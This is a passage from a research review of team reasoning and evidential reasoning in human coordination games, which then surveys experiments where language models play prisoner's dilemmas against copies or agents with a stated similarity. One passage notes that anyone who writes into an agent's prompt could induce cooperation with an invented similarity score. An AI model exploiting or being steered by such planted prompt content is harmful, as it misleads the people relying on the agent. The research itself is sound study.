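Colman and colleagues predicted that the two stories about a public cause would make people think about the group, and that the two about gambling would make them think about themselves. People's choices fit this prediction, even though the payoffs favoured the opposite pattern. Altruists and evidential reasoners should both have cooperated most in the prize draw, where a small sacrifice produced the largest gain. This is good evidence that how a situation is framed can outweigh its payoffs, as we would expect from Bacharach's theory. It doesn't show that the frame worked by changing how people reasoned, since a story about charity could also make them more generous. The charity story also described the other person as a best friend, while the prize draw described them as a neighbour.

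In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, Sugden (2008) objected that the first experiment couldn't distinguish team reasoning from a "prosocial" concern for both players' payoffs. In these games, each option adds a fixed amount to the pair's total whatever the partner does. In the charity story, the better option adds £11 and the selfish one £10, so someone who cares equally about both people can choose the £11 option without considering what the partner will do.

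The second experiment is harder to explain by generosity alone. It dropped the stories and used five abstract games, each with three options, called C, D and E here. In each game, both players do better if both choose C than if both choose E, but both choosing E is the only Nash equilibrium. If one player chooses C, the other always does better by choosing something else. In the first game, for example, two players who choose C get £8 each, but a player who switches to D while the other stays with C gets £9.

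| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best reply to a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

More than half of the players chose C in every game, as team reasoning predicts. Between 76% and 88% of them, depending on the game, expected their partner to choose it too. A selfish causal reasoner with that expectation would have taken the extra pound.

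Sugden thought the most credible explanation was that some players were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory. The last column of the table, which is derived from the payoffs, supports this explanation. In the first game, D pays £9, £7 or £5 depending on the partner's choice, which averages £7, while C averages £6. A level-1 player therefore picks D, which was the second most popular choice. In games 2 and 5 the level-1 choice is E, which was also the second most popular. In game 4 both kinds of player should pick C, and 86% of players did.

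Games 1 and 4 make the most useful comparison. In both, two players who choose C get £8 each and two who choose E get £6 each, so the gain from cooperating can't explain why the share choosing C rose from 53% to 86%. Game 3 fits less well. C and D are equally good replies to a random partner in that game, and if level-1 players split evenly between them, few players could have been team reasoners, since 40% chose D.

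Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, offered an evidential explanation instead. A player who expects the partner to choose as they do will see C as good news, because C for both is the best of the matching outcomes. Krueger added that Colman and colleagues had observed only the players' choices, not their reasoning. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) replied in *Team reasoning and collective rationality* that evidential theory fails in simple games where the best plan for the team gives the players different parts. This is a fair objection to evidential reasoning as a general theory of coordination, but in all five of their own games the best plan has both players choosing C. The objection therefore suggests a better test but doesn't answer Krueger's criticism of the original one.

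Later experiments gave cognitive hierarchy theory a larger role. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Multi-Heuristic Strategy Choice*, concluded that level-1 reasoning had the most influence in the games they studied, although people also used team reasoning quite often. They also reported strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player picks the option that would turn out best if the partner foresaw it and responded to it. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, suspect that these games, with tables of nine or sixteen outcomes, overtaxed the players, which may partly explain the strength of level-1 reasoning.

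### Coordination games that separate the theories

A simpler kind of game has five options. Four of them pay each player 10 if both pick the same one, and the fifth pays each player 9 if both pick it. The players have no easy way to tell the four 10s apart, so if both pick a 10, they match a quarter of the time and get 2.5 each on average. If both pick the 9, they get 9 each, so a team reasoner picks the 9. A level-1 player thinks the partner is equally likely to pick any of the five, and so picks a 10.

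*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with games of this type in Amsterdam and Nottingham. According to Faillo and colleagues' summary, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, while people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often, a pattern that fits neither theory. Based on all their games, including some with meaningful labels, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

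They suggested that the difference may have come from other games played in between, in which participants had to choose the same label. In Amsterdam, the obvious label in those games was often the odd one out, which may have prepared participants there to see that an option could be useful because it was unlike the rest. If so, people may be willing to reason as a team and still miss the team's best plan.

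The games with labels raise a further problem for cognitive hierarchy theory. When every label pays the same, a level-1 player who expects random choices has no reason to prefer any of them, yet people match far more often than they would by chance. In one version of the theory, level-0 players pick whatever stands out to them, and others respond to that. But Bardsley and Ule describe earlier experiments in which people who had to pick the same whole number as a partner tended to pick 1, although 1 was not the most common answer when people could name any number. The players seem to have looked for a number that would work for both of them rather than picking the first one that came to mind.

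Bardsley and Ule's own study used the number game described earlier, in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, win that number if they match, and lose the larger number if they differ. Against a random partner, picking 10 loses 8 units on average, while picking 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest possible average loss. Cognitive hierarchy theory therefore predicts 2 or 3, while team reasoning predicts 10. Of the 44 people who played with each other in Amsterdam, 64% picked 10 and 7% picked 2 or 3.

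The same people also played a version in which a computer picked at random for their partner. Only six of the 44 then picked 10, and 68% of all the players changed their answer between the two versions. If they had been treating human partners as random, the two sets of answers should have been similar. The cognitive hierarchy prediction also failed in the random version, where the most common choice was 1. Picking 1 is a small mistake, because picking 2 exposes a player to exactly the same losses but pays more for a match.

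A second experiment tested whether 10 was popular just because it is a conspicuous number, by moving the best joint answer to 7, 8 or 5. In the hardest version, a match paid 4 units on every number except one, which the players had to find by solving 9ˣ = 59,049 (the answer is 5). In each version, between 46% and 50% of people picked the best joint number, and few picked the low numbers that suit a random partner.

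Those percentages understate how willing people were to follow the joint plan. In a comparison condition, a computer chose in the partner's place, and the players knew it would pick the best joint number. Only 44 of the 90 people gave the matching answer, the same number as when the partner chose freely. Many of the others probably couldn't do the arithmetic, or didn't try. Some people were also more cautious with a human partner. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 26 picked a lower number with the human than with the computer.

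Bardsley and Ule's results are strong evidence against crude guessing as the main explanation, but they don't favour team reasoning over evidential reasoning. An evidential reasoner would also pick 10 with a human partner, if the partner was at least about 41% similar, and 2 or 3 with a computer that chose at random.

### When people drop the best joint plan

Faillo and colleagues studied which features of a game lead people to use team reasoning. They had 126 students in Trento play 18 games, each with three options shown as circles on a screen. Two options were mirror images and the third was different. If the players picked the same circle, each got the amount shown for them. Otherwise, they got nothing.

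Team reasoning predicts that everyone will pick the third option, because it is the only one that both players can single out. If both choose between the mirror images instead, they have only an even chance of matching. In the five games below, level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will pick the third option, because one of the others always offers more.

| Mirror-image options (euros to each player) | Third option | Chose the third option |
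|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 14% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 2% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 44% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 89% |

Neither theory comes close to explaining the whole table. Every student played every game, so the variation between games can't be due to team reasoners playing some and level-k players playing others. Most students followed the best joint plan in some games but not in others. Faillo and colleagues found some differences between individuals but no clear types, except perhaps a minority of under 10% who used team reasoning throughout.

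When the third option paid one of the players one euro less, the share of players choosing it fell from 44% to 2%. This result fits a conjecture by Faillo and colleagues that people more easily see themselves as playing a part in a joint plan when everyone benefits equally. Equality may also have helped both players pick out the same option, since the third option is the only equal one when it pays 8 each. But equality isn't essential, as 69% still chose the third option in a game where it paid 11 and 10 and the mirror images paid 12 and 9.

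Another explanation is that many people reason as a team, but naively. They see that 10 each is best for "us" and choose it without noticing that two options give that result. Faillo and colleagues accept that this could account for the main patterns in their own data. They doubt it as a general explanation because of an experiment in Chicago by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, in which two people had to pick the same building. Pairs did well by choosing the famous Sears Tower when the payoffs were equal, but did no better than chance when each building paid one person slightly more than the other. The Sears Tower was still just as famous, so even a naive team reasoner should have kept choosing it.

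### Friends and strangers

If identifying with a group triggers team reasoning, people should coordinate better with partners they feel close to. Thom and colleagues tested this twice, using games like the one with four 10s and a 9. They showed the options as cards and shuffled them separately for each player, so players couldn't coordinate by picking the same position.

In the first experiment, 632 people played online with strangers. Half of them read a text full of words like "we" and "our", learned that their partner shared their nationality and political preference, and faced a lottery that both partners would win or lose together. None of this made people feel noticeably closer to their partner or choose differently. People who reported more closeness made more of the choices that team reasoning recommends, but the correlation was only 0.18.

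For the second experiment, 220 people each came to a laboratory with a friend. Half played with the friend and half with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did (4.5 versus 2.2 on the closeness scale), but they didn't do better. Out of 20 choices, friends made 10.0 on average that fitted team reasoning, and strangers made 9.6. Friends picked the same card as their partner 4.6 times on average, and strangers did so 5.2 times. Neither of these two differences in choices was statistically significant.

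Thom and colleagues then sorted the players by their whole pattern of choices. A team-reasoning pattern fitted 46.4% of strangers but only 20.6% of friends, and most of the friends chose the highest number. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, and average scores had shown no difference between the groups, so the gap needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

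The researchers think they got this result because the friends tried to predict each other instead of asking what the pair should do. Friends' choices followed what they believed about their partner's priorities, while strangers' choices followed how close they felt to their partner. But the friends' beliefs didn't predict what their partners cared about. Knowing someone well may therefore lead people to reason as individuals, even when that knowledge doesn't help.

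### When people know the other player's move

Very few of these experiments try to separate team reasoning from evidential reasoning. The best-known result on that question comes from a 1992 prisoner's dilemma study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Students played a series of one-off games against different opponents. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. In some games, the students learned their opponent's choice before making their own.

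When participants knew that their opponent had defected, 3% of them cooperated. That rose to 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and to 37% when they didn't know what the opponent had done.

The drop in cooperation from 37% to 16% when players learn that their partner has cooperated is hard to reconcile with most explanations of cooperation. An altruist has at least as much reason to cooperate after learning this. So does a team reasoner, whether of Bacharach's kind or of Sugden's, because the partner's move is no longer in doubt. Evidential reasoning predicts the drop, since a player's choice gives no new evidence about a move the player already knows.

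Shafir and Tversky explained the result a little differently. They thought people who don't know the other player's move often fail to think through what they would do in each case, and that some act *as if* their choice could influence the other player without really believing it. A defender of team reasoning could also say that learning the opponent's move changes the frame from "What should we do?" to "What should I do?", because only one move is still open. Both explanations are possible, but they are adjustments made after the fact, whereas evidential reasoning predicts the drop in cooperation directly.

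Evidential reasoning doesn't explain why 16% of students cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated, but only 3% did when they knew the other player had defected. The students who returned cooperation may have had a habit of repaying kindness, or they may have been team reasoners who needed assurance. The 3% figure counts against Bacharach's version of team reasoning. Cooperating with a defector in that game raises the pair's average from 30 points to 55, so a player who cared only about the average would have done it.

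### Does expecting cooperation cause it?

Evidential reasoning depends on what psychologists call *social projection*, people's tendency to expect others to choose as they do. According to Krueger, people project strongly onto members of their own groups and much less onto outsiders. Thom and colleagues found a similar pattern. The correlation between how much players cared about matching and how much they thought their partner cared was 0.63 among friends and 0.34 among strangers.

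In *Social projection and person perception in experimental games*, Krueger reviews experiments in which people who projected more strongly were more likely to cooperate. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, also hold that people in one-off games often use their own action to predict what others will do. But the link between projection and cooperation could arise in several ways. People may cooperate because they see their choice as good news about what others will do, as the evidential account says. They may decide to cooperate for some other reason and then assume others will do the same. Or they may cooperate because they were already optimistic about their partner, as a person who needs assurance before joining a team would.

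Comparing cooperators with defectors can't settle which of these is right. p and q are two beliefs held by one person, about what the partner will do if that person cooperates and if that person defects. Suppose 80% of cooperators expect their partner to cooperate and only 30% of defectors do. Cooperators could be more optimistic than defectors about what their partners will do, with nobody thinking that their own choice makes a difference. The gap between p and q would then be zero for everyone, despite the 50-point difference between the groups. The same doubt applies to the high expectations among the players who chose C in Colman and colleagues' games.

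A simple calculation suggests how large the gap might reasonably be. Suppose a player has no idea what share of people cooperate and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the player counts their own choice as one observation, cooperating raises the expected share to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third. The gap is one third, which is too small to justify cooperating on the standard matrix.

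The same gap would be enough in Colman and colleagues' prize draw, where the threshold is 25%, and would break even in the poker game. It would be too small in the charity and crop-trial stories, yet players cooperated most in those. To explain this by projection, Krueger would have to say that people projected much more strongly when the story was about a public cause. That is conceivable, but the story would then explain most of the difference in cooperation.

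Thom and colleagues also argue that projection can't fully explain their results. Telling people what they had in common with their partner made the partner seem more similar but didn't change their choices. Controlling for how similar the partner seemed only reduced the correlation between closeness and team reasoning from 0.18 to 0.13. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the information only raised perceived similarity from 3.1 to 3.3, and a partner who seems similar in general may not seem likely to pick the same card.

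Projection probably causes some cooperation, and the best evidence is that so much cooperation disappears when people know the other player's move. It is still unclear how much of the correlation comes from people's choices shaping their expectations. An experimenter could ask people for both p and q before they choose, then test whether the gap between the two predicts cooperation better than their average does.

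### Which designs carry over to language models

People evidently mix these modes of reasoning, and the mixture changes with the game. Team reasoning explains people's choices best when the players' interests coincide and the joint plan is easy to see and fair to both. Crude guessing becomes more common when the game is complicated, and support for evidential reasoning is clearest in the one-off dilemma. Dal Bó's students also cooperated more when a game might continue for later rounds. Because people have no fixed rate of team reasoning, any comparison with a model has to use the same game for both.

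Percentages also mean something different for a model. When 64% of people pick 10, most of them have a reason that the rest lack or reject, whereas a 64% split among instances of one model given the same prompt comes from random sampling. Running more instances measures that model's disposition more precisely, but studying a population requires testing many models or many prompts.

The easiest design to transfer to language models is the one that reveals the other player's move. An experimenter can give the same dilemma to separate instances of a model, telling some that the copy cooperated, some that it defected, and others nothing about its move. Each instance sees only one version, so the order of the questions can't affect the answers the way it might with people.

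An experimenter can add the random computer partner with one sentence in the prompt. This control separates a model that responds to its partner's reasoning from one that would make the same choice with any partner. Bardsley and Ule's puzzles may work better on models than on people, because a current model can easily solve 9ˣ = 59,049. If a model avoided 5 in that game, the experimenter could rule out bad arithmetic and look at what the model believed about its partner.

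Card games need more care because copies may share a habit of picking the first option on a list, which would let them match on one of the four 10s without reasoning about each other. Thom and colleagues' version deals with this by shuffling the cards separately for each player, and the prompt should mention this. Faillo and colleagues showed both players the same layout, which was harmless with people who had only weak preferences about position but might not be with copies.

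Cognitive hierarchy theory becomes less plausible when the players know they are copies. It assumes that each player expects the others to think fewer steps ahead, and an instance has little reason to expect this of another run of the same model. The instance might still expect this, because people in its training text often assume they have thought further than everyone else. An experimenter can check by describing the other player as a copy in one prompt and as a much weaker model in another.

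An instance paired with its copy may be in a similar position to the friends in Thom and colleagues' study. It has a lot of information about the other player, which could lead it to predict what the copy will do instead of reasoning about what the two of them should do. The friends predicted badly, but a copy should be easier to predict, so this individual approach might succeed for the instance.

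Models also allow an experiment on projection that would be very hard to run on people. The experimenter can insert a randomly selected choice, cooperation or defection, into an instance's earlier output and then ask it what its copy will do. If the prediction changes with the inserted choice, choices affect expectations, and differences in prior optimism can't explain the result. To test whether expectations also affect choices, the experimenter would give other instances different evidence about how closely a copy's choices follow their own and see whether they cooperate more when the evidence indicates a stronger connection.

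## How language models play dilemmas against copies and similar agents

The most direct way to learn how a model treats a copy is to tell it that the other player is a copy and see whether its play changes. Later experiments gave models a percentage for how closely the other player's reasoning resembles their own. This allows a sharper test, because the evidential account predicts the percentage at which cooperation should begin.

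### Telling a model that it faces itself

*The AI in the Mirror* reports three studies of a repeated public goods game with four models from 2024 and 2025. In the two-player version, each player receives 10 points in each of 20 rounds and may put any number into a common pool, which grows by 60% before the players split it equally. Each point contributed therefore gives each player 0.8 points. In a single round, a selfish causal reasoner would contribute nothing, while an evidential reasoner would contribute everything at any similarity above 25%.

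In half of the games, Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other half, they gave the opponent the model's own name, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o. Both versions describe an AI, so a general stereotype about AIs can't explain a difference in how the models played. They also told some players to prioritise collective welfare and others to prioritise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination. In the first two studies, the names were false. GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

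The table shows how many more points out of 10 each model contributed per round when the prompt named the model as its own opponent. It covers pairs in which both players had the same instruction.

| Model | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
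| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, all four models gave less to a supposed copy when both players had the collective instruction, and more when both had the selfish one. (One passage of the paper has the selfish pairs giving less as well, but its table and its summary of the findings both show more.)

None of the three accounts predicts that a model told to serve the common good will be less generous to its copy. Long and Teplica suspect that the models became wary of an opponent with abilities like their own. Another possible explanation is that the instructions had less effect in the named prompt. Players told to serve the common good probably start near the top of the range and players told to be selfish near the bottom, so anything that weakens the instructions will pull both towards the middle. The anonymous prompt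 opened with the instruction, while the named prompt put it after the sentence about the opponent, where it may have carried less weight.

For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each choice. Across all nine combinations of instructions, the average size of the effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction changed in 14 of 36 cases. Because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 had noticed the repetition, commenting in one game on the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules. In another comment, it took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it was playing "another AI". If models don't recognise their own names, this design doesn't test how they treat a copy.

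Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under identical instructions for 50 games per condition. If the pool still grew by 60%, a player would get back only 0.4 points for each point contributed, which would raise the evidential threshold to 50%. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more. Both had given less in the first study. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 gave less and Sonnet didn't change. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instruction.

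The wording of the prompts could also explain some of this. The third study adapted its prompts from the second, where the anonymous prompt described a game "against another AI" and mentioned "your opponent", while the named prompt described a game "with" the model. The friendlier wording could have raised contributions by itself. But it can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o and Sonnet mostly gave less under the named prompt in the second study.

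Reciprocity could also affect the results, because the games were repeated. In the first study, every model except Llama 4 gave two or three points more or less to a supposed copy in the opening round, before its opponent had done anything, so the models weren't merely reacting to events in the game. But they knew that 19 more rounds would follow, and a copy might look like a more (or less) reliable partner for a long game. These studies are good evidence that small changes to a prompt alter how models play against supposed copies, but they do little to explain why.

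### Shared identity or shared choices

A model that learns it is facing a copy learns both that the other player is the same model and that it will probably make the same choice. A model loyal to its own kind would respond to the shared identity, while an evidential reasoner should respond only to the connection between the choices.

Za and colleagues tested the effects of correlation and identity separately. Some prompts linked the other player's choices to the model's own, and the researchers varied whether that player was a stranger or the model itself. Kundu and colleagues describe the method as telling agents whether the other player will reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. Za and colleagues conclude that apparent self-recognition works through an inference about correlated behaviour, and that identity itself adds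 nothing.

This is the most important result for our question. It counts against both a habit of favouring one's own kind and the idea that the thought "this is me" is enough to put a model in a team frame. It doesn't rule out every form of team reasoning, because Sugden's team reasoner cooperates when it is assured that the other will reason in the same way, and a stranger who will reach the same conclusion provides that assurance just as well as a copy does.

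Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families. Some models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". One possible explanation is that philosophers on both sides of Newcomb's problem consider their own answer the rational one, so a model's training could have linked the word to either answer. The researchers could forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios from its choices in only five to ten others. These forecasts accounted for about half of the variation on average, and 70% for the most predictable model. This suggests that models have fairly stable dispositions, but results from one family don't reliably predict how another will behave.

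### Raising the stated similarity from 0% to 100%

Telling a model that the other player will or won't reach the same conclusion tests only the two extremes of similarity. Kundu and colleagues also tested the levels in between. They gave nine models the standard matrix with neutral labels for the two actions, told each to maximise its own points in a single round, and stated a similarity between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each model answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers for every condition.

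As we have seen, recent models nearly always defect when nobody mentions similarity. With the score, the models fell into four groups:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as similarity rose, up to a peak of 70% cooperation at 80% similarity, and then fell back to zero.
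- GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout and cooperated only slightly more at high scores.

The six models in the first group reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, about where the evidential calculation predicts the switch. On the two readings of the score described earlier, the calculation favors cooperation above 50% (the other player goes along) or above 75% (the two moves match), so a model tested in steps of ten should switch by 60% or by 80%. A mixture of the two readings would produce a gradual rise in cooperation between those points, and Gemini and Grok roughly showed this pattern.

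Claude Haiku's drop in cooperation above 80% similarity is harder to explain by the calculation, since the case for cooperating keeps getting stronger up to 100%. But high similarity also strengthens an argument for defecting. In some of its written answers, the model argues that defection dominates, that a player who reasons identically will see this too, and that both will therefore defect. An instance that accepts this argument treats its own conclusion as already settled and uses the similarity only to predict what the copy will do.

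Changing the payoffs gave the evidential account its best support. When the researchers raised the other player's gain from 2 points to 5 and then 10, the calculated threshold fell from 50% to 20% and 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma also began cooperating at lower scores, and did so nearly always above a point somewhere between 10% and 30%. Claude Haiku began to cooperate at lower scores too, but still cooperated less at very high ones, and GPT-5.4 mini's play didn't change. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to any model's play.

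A fixed degree of altruism can't explain why cooperation rose with similarity while the payoffs stayed the same. Reciprocity can't either, because there was only one round. The prompt's hint that the similarity score was a "twist" can't explain why the models switched to cooperating at a lower score when the other player's gain was larger, because the wording was the same for all payoffs.

More reasoning also brought play closer to the calculation, at least in Gemini, the only model that Kundu and colleagues tested at four levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the setting they used elsewhere, its cooperation rose gradually. At high effort, it defected below 50% and cooperated above it, as an evidential reasoner should if the percentage is how often the other player makes the same choice. Cooperation at the boundary therefore doesn't look like a mistake that more careful reasoning would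 correct.

### Three players, and games other than the dilemma

The evidential account does less well when a third player joins. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, an evidential reasoner's expected gain from contributing is

b − ½

which is positive at any similarity above 50%. That is the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from cooperating is 2b − 1.

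| Stated similarity | Gain from cooperating, prisoner's dilemma | Gain from contributing, three players |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An evidential reasoner should therefore make the same choice in both games at every score. Of the five models Kundu and colleagues tested on this game, only Gemini came close to this, contributing at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

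Kundu and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower chance that both of the other players will contribute, but as shown above, this chance doesn't affect the threshold. The ambiguity of the similarity score doesn't help explain the drop either, because a score of 100% can only mean that all three players contribute and get 1.5 points each, or none does and each gets 1. A player who accepts evidential reasoning should easily choose to contribute, and DeepSeek and Gemma both made the equivalent choice every time with two players.

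The smaller gain may partly explain the failure, since a model that reasons only briefly is more likely to get a close comparison wrong. But DeepSeek also failed in the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers name prices from 2 to 5. At 100% similarity it usually didn't name 5, even though sellers who name the same price do best at 5. Gemma named 5 only at 100% similarity, and then only about 60% of the time. These models may have learned how to treat a twin in the much-discussed prisoner's dilemma without learning a general method that works in less familiar games, while Gemini seems closer to having such a method.

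GPT-5.4 mini, which always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, did respond to the similarity score in the stag hunt. In this game, two stag hunters get 5 each, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. How often the model hunted stag changed with the score, but it rose and fell in a way that Kundu and colleagues couldn't explain. The model resembles a causal reasoner in one respect, because a causal reasoner can use information about the other player in the stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what the other does, but has no use for it in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is better either way.

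Most models already hunted the stag when they knew nothing about their similarity to the other player, and switched to the hare when the similarity score was low. This makes sense for both causal and evidential reasoners, because a player who leans towards the stag can expect a similar player to lean the same way, but has less reason to expect this of a dissimilar one. Claude Haiku was too cautious, hunting the stag less often at every score below 80% than with no score.

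Kundu and colleagues also used the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 points each. If only one does, that driver gains 1 point from the other. Most models swerved about 90% of the time by default, which is the equilibrium for independent players, and nearly always when given a similarity score. But Gemma always went straight at 0% similarity, which makes sense only if a completely dissimilar driver does the opposite and swerves. In some of its answers to the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma instead treated a dissimilar player as choosing independently, so a single model can interpret the same score in two incompatible ways.

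### Scores that carry no information

An evidential reasoner should care about the reason behind a similarity score, because only some kinds of similarity reveal what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues therefore told models that the score came from a particular test that both agents had taken. Some tests were relevant, such as a set of decision problems like Newcomb's. A careers questionnaire, with items like how much the agent would enjoy driving a bus, was less so. The least relevant tests used sequences of coin tosses and die rolls. The researchers discarded each agent's own answers and assigned it sequences generated by an outside process, so matching sequences gave no evidence about what the other agent would do.

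The choice of test made little difference, even though the prompt told models to "think hard" about how much it mattered. Models started cooperating slightly earlier with scores based on the decision problems, or on the similarity game itself, than with most other scores. The next table compares the random scores with two wordings of an unexplained score, for the four models that cooperated at all.

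| Model | Score stated as similarity | Same score stated as difference | Score based on coin tosses or dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rises gradually to full cooperation | Almost unchanged | Still cooperates at high scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Switches sharply to full cooperation | Cooperates slightly less | Mostly treats the score as noise |
| Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply to full cooperation | Cooperates only at 0% difference | Mostly treats the score as noise |
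| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 80%, then falls to zero | Always defects | Still cooperates at high scores |

Even the two models that recognised the noise did so only partly. When the coin tosses or die rolls matched 100% of the time, the two models still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases.

Gemini and Claude Haiku may still have been reasoning evidentially. After describing the test, the prompt stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own and explained what this meant. A model that trusts its prompt could accept that statement despite its poor basis and then do the evidential calculation correctly. Its only mistake would be believing the statement. This would still be a practical problem, because anyone who can write into such an agent's prompt could get it to cooperate by making up a number.

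Other results are harder to explain by trust in the prompt. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score had been computed but was "currently not available for display". This could be reasonable for a player who would have guessed a high score, but the models didn't make that guess when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Gemma stopped cooperating at any score below a perfect match when the score was worded as a difference (30% different instead of 70% similar), although the two mean the same thing. Claude Haiku's odd peak at 80% disappeared when the prompt attributed the score to a test, even an irrelevant one. Its cooperation then rose with similarity and was generally high from 60% upwards, so the drop in the original experiment isn't a fixed trait of the model.

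Prompts also affect cooperation in repeated games. *More at Stake* reports that when no payoff exceeded 1, all five models tested cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. Larger payoffs reversed this for Claude and Gemini. Kundu and colleagues saw no such effect when they multiplied payoffs, but they only increased the payoffs and didn't vary the persona.

### Models that judge their own similarity

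Agents can use similarity in practice only if someone measures it. Kundu and colleagues tried two methods on five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. In the first, they counted how often two models gave the same answers. In the second, they showed one model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to rate how similar the two were. They didn't show the rating model its own answers again or tell it what the rating was for.

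The models rated each other as highly similar, and nearly all the scores from both methods fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, on which the models' answers agreed far less often but their ratings stayed high. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which one it judged, and they fell when the judge saw the other model's answers without the reasoning. Fluent reasoning in a familiar style may be enough to make another model seem similar.

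The researchers then gave these scores back to the models before a round of the prisoner's dilemma. On the standard matrix, each cooperative move adds one point to the pair's total, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative moves. With the counted scores from Humanity's Last Exam, the average payoff was 1.02, so the models cooperated 2% of the time. With their own ratings from the same exam, they cooperated 62% of the time.

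This doesn't show that the lower score was right, because two models can get different answers wrong in a mathematics exam and still treat dilemmas alike. A rating should depend on whether the models' choices in the dilemma are connected. By that standard, the high ratings involving GPT-5.4 mini were wrong, because it defected whatever the score. The best result for any set of ratings was an average payoff of 1.80, or 80% cooperation. Five models would produce exactly this result if one always defected and the other four always cooperated. The defector would then average 2.6 points a game and the others 1.6.

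Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that cooperation based on similarity can be poorly grounded, and that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models. A mistaken belief in similarity harms an agent in a way that a mistaken contract does not, because nothing stops the other player from defecting. An evidential reasoner needs an accurate estimate of b, and current models seem much better at using that estimate than at checking it.

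### Inferring similarity from past play

Most agents will never receive a similarity score, so they would have to infer similarity from how the other player has behaved. Meulemans and colleagues studied agents in this position. According to Kundu and colleagues, some agents in these experiments saw the complete history of their own games with their partner, while others saw how they and their partner had each played against the same scripted opponents. Meulemans and colleagues report that in simple social dilemmas, where standard theory predicts mutual defection, agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation.

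A record of earlier games with a partner shows how similar the partner is, but also whether the partner deserves reward or punishment, so a reciprocator could use the same record. Separate games against scripted opponents are more informative because the two agents have never met and have nothing to repay. However, a player who judges others by reputation could still reward a partner for treating the scripted opponents well.

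One comparison would distinguish agents that respond to inferred similarity from those that respond to reputation. Suppose an agent and its partner both defected against several scripted opponents in the same rounds. An agent that infers similarity from these matching records should expect its partner to choose as it does, and so should cooperate. An agent that goes by reputation should defect, because its partner has a bad record. If the partner had instead cooperated with all the opponents that the agent defected against, both predictions would reverse.

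The findings of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, point in the opposite direction from those of Meulemans and colleagues. Their agents also ran the same model, but in most of the games they cooperated less as they saw more of the history. The planning may explain the difference. An agent that plans as the embedded-agent theory describes takes a long run of matching defections as evidence that it is facing a copy, but an agent that reads the same record as a list of grievances takes it as a reason to keep defecting. Access to a partner's history is therefore not enough to produce cooperation between copies, because its effect depends on what the agent uses it to work out.

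### What a selfish instruction leaves untested

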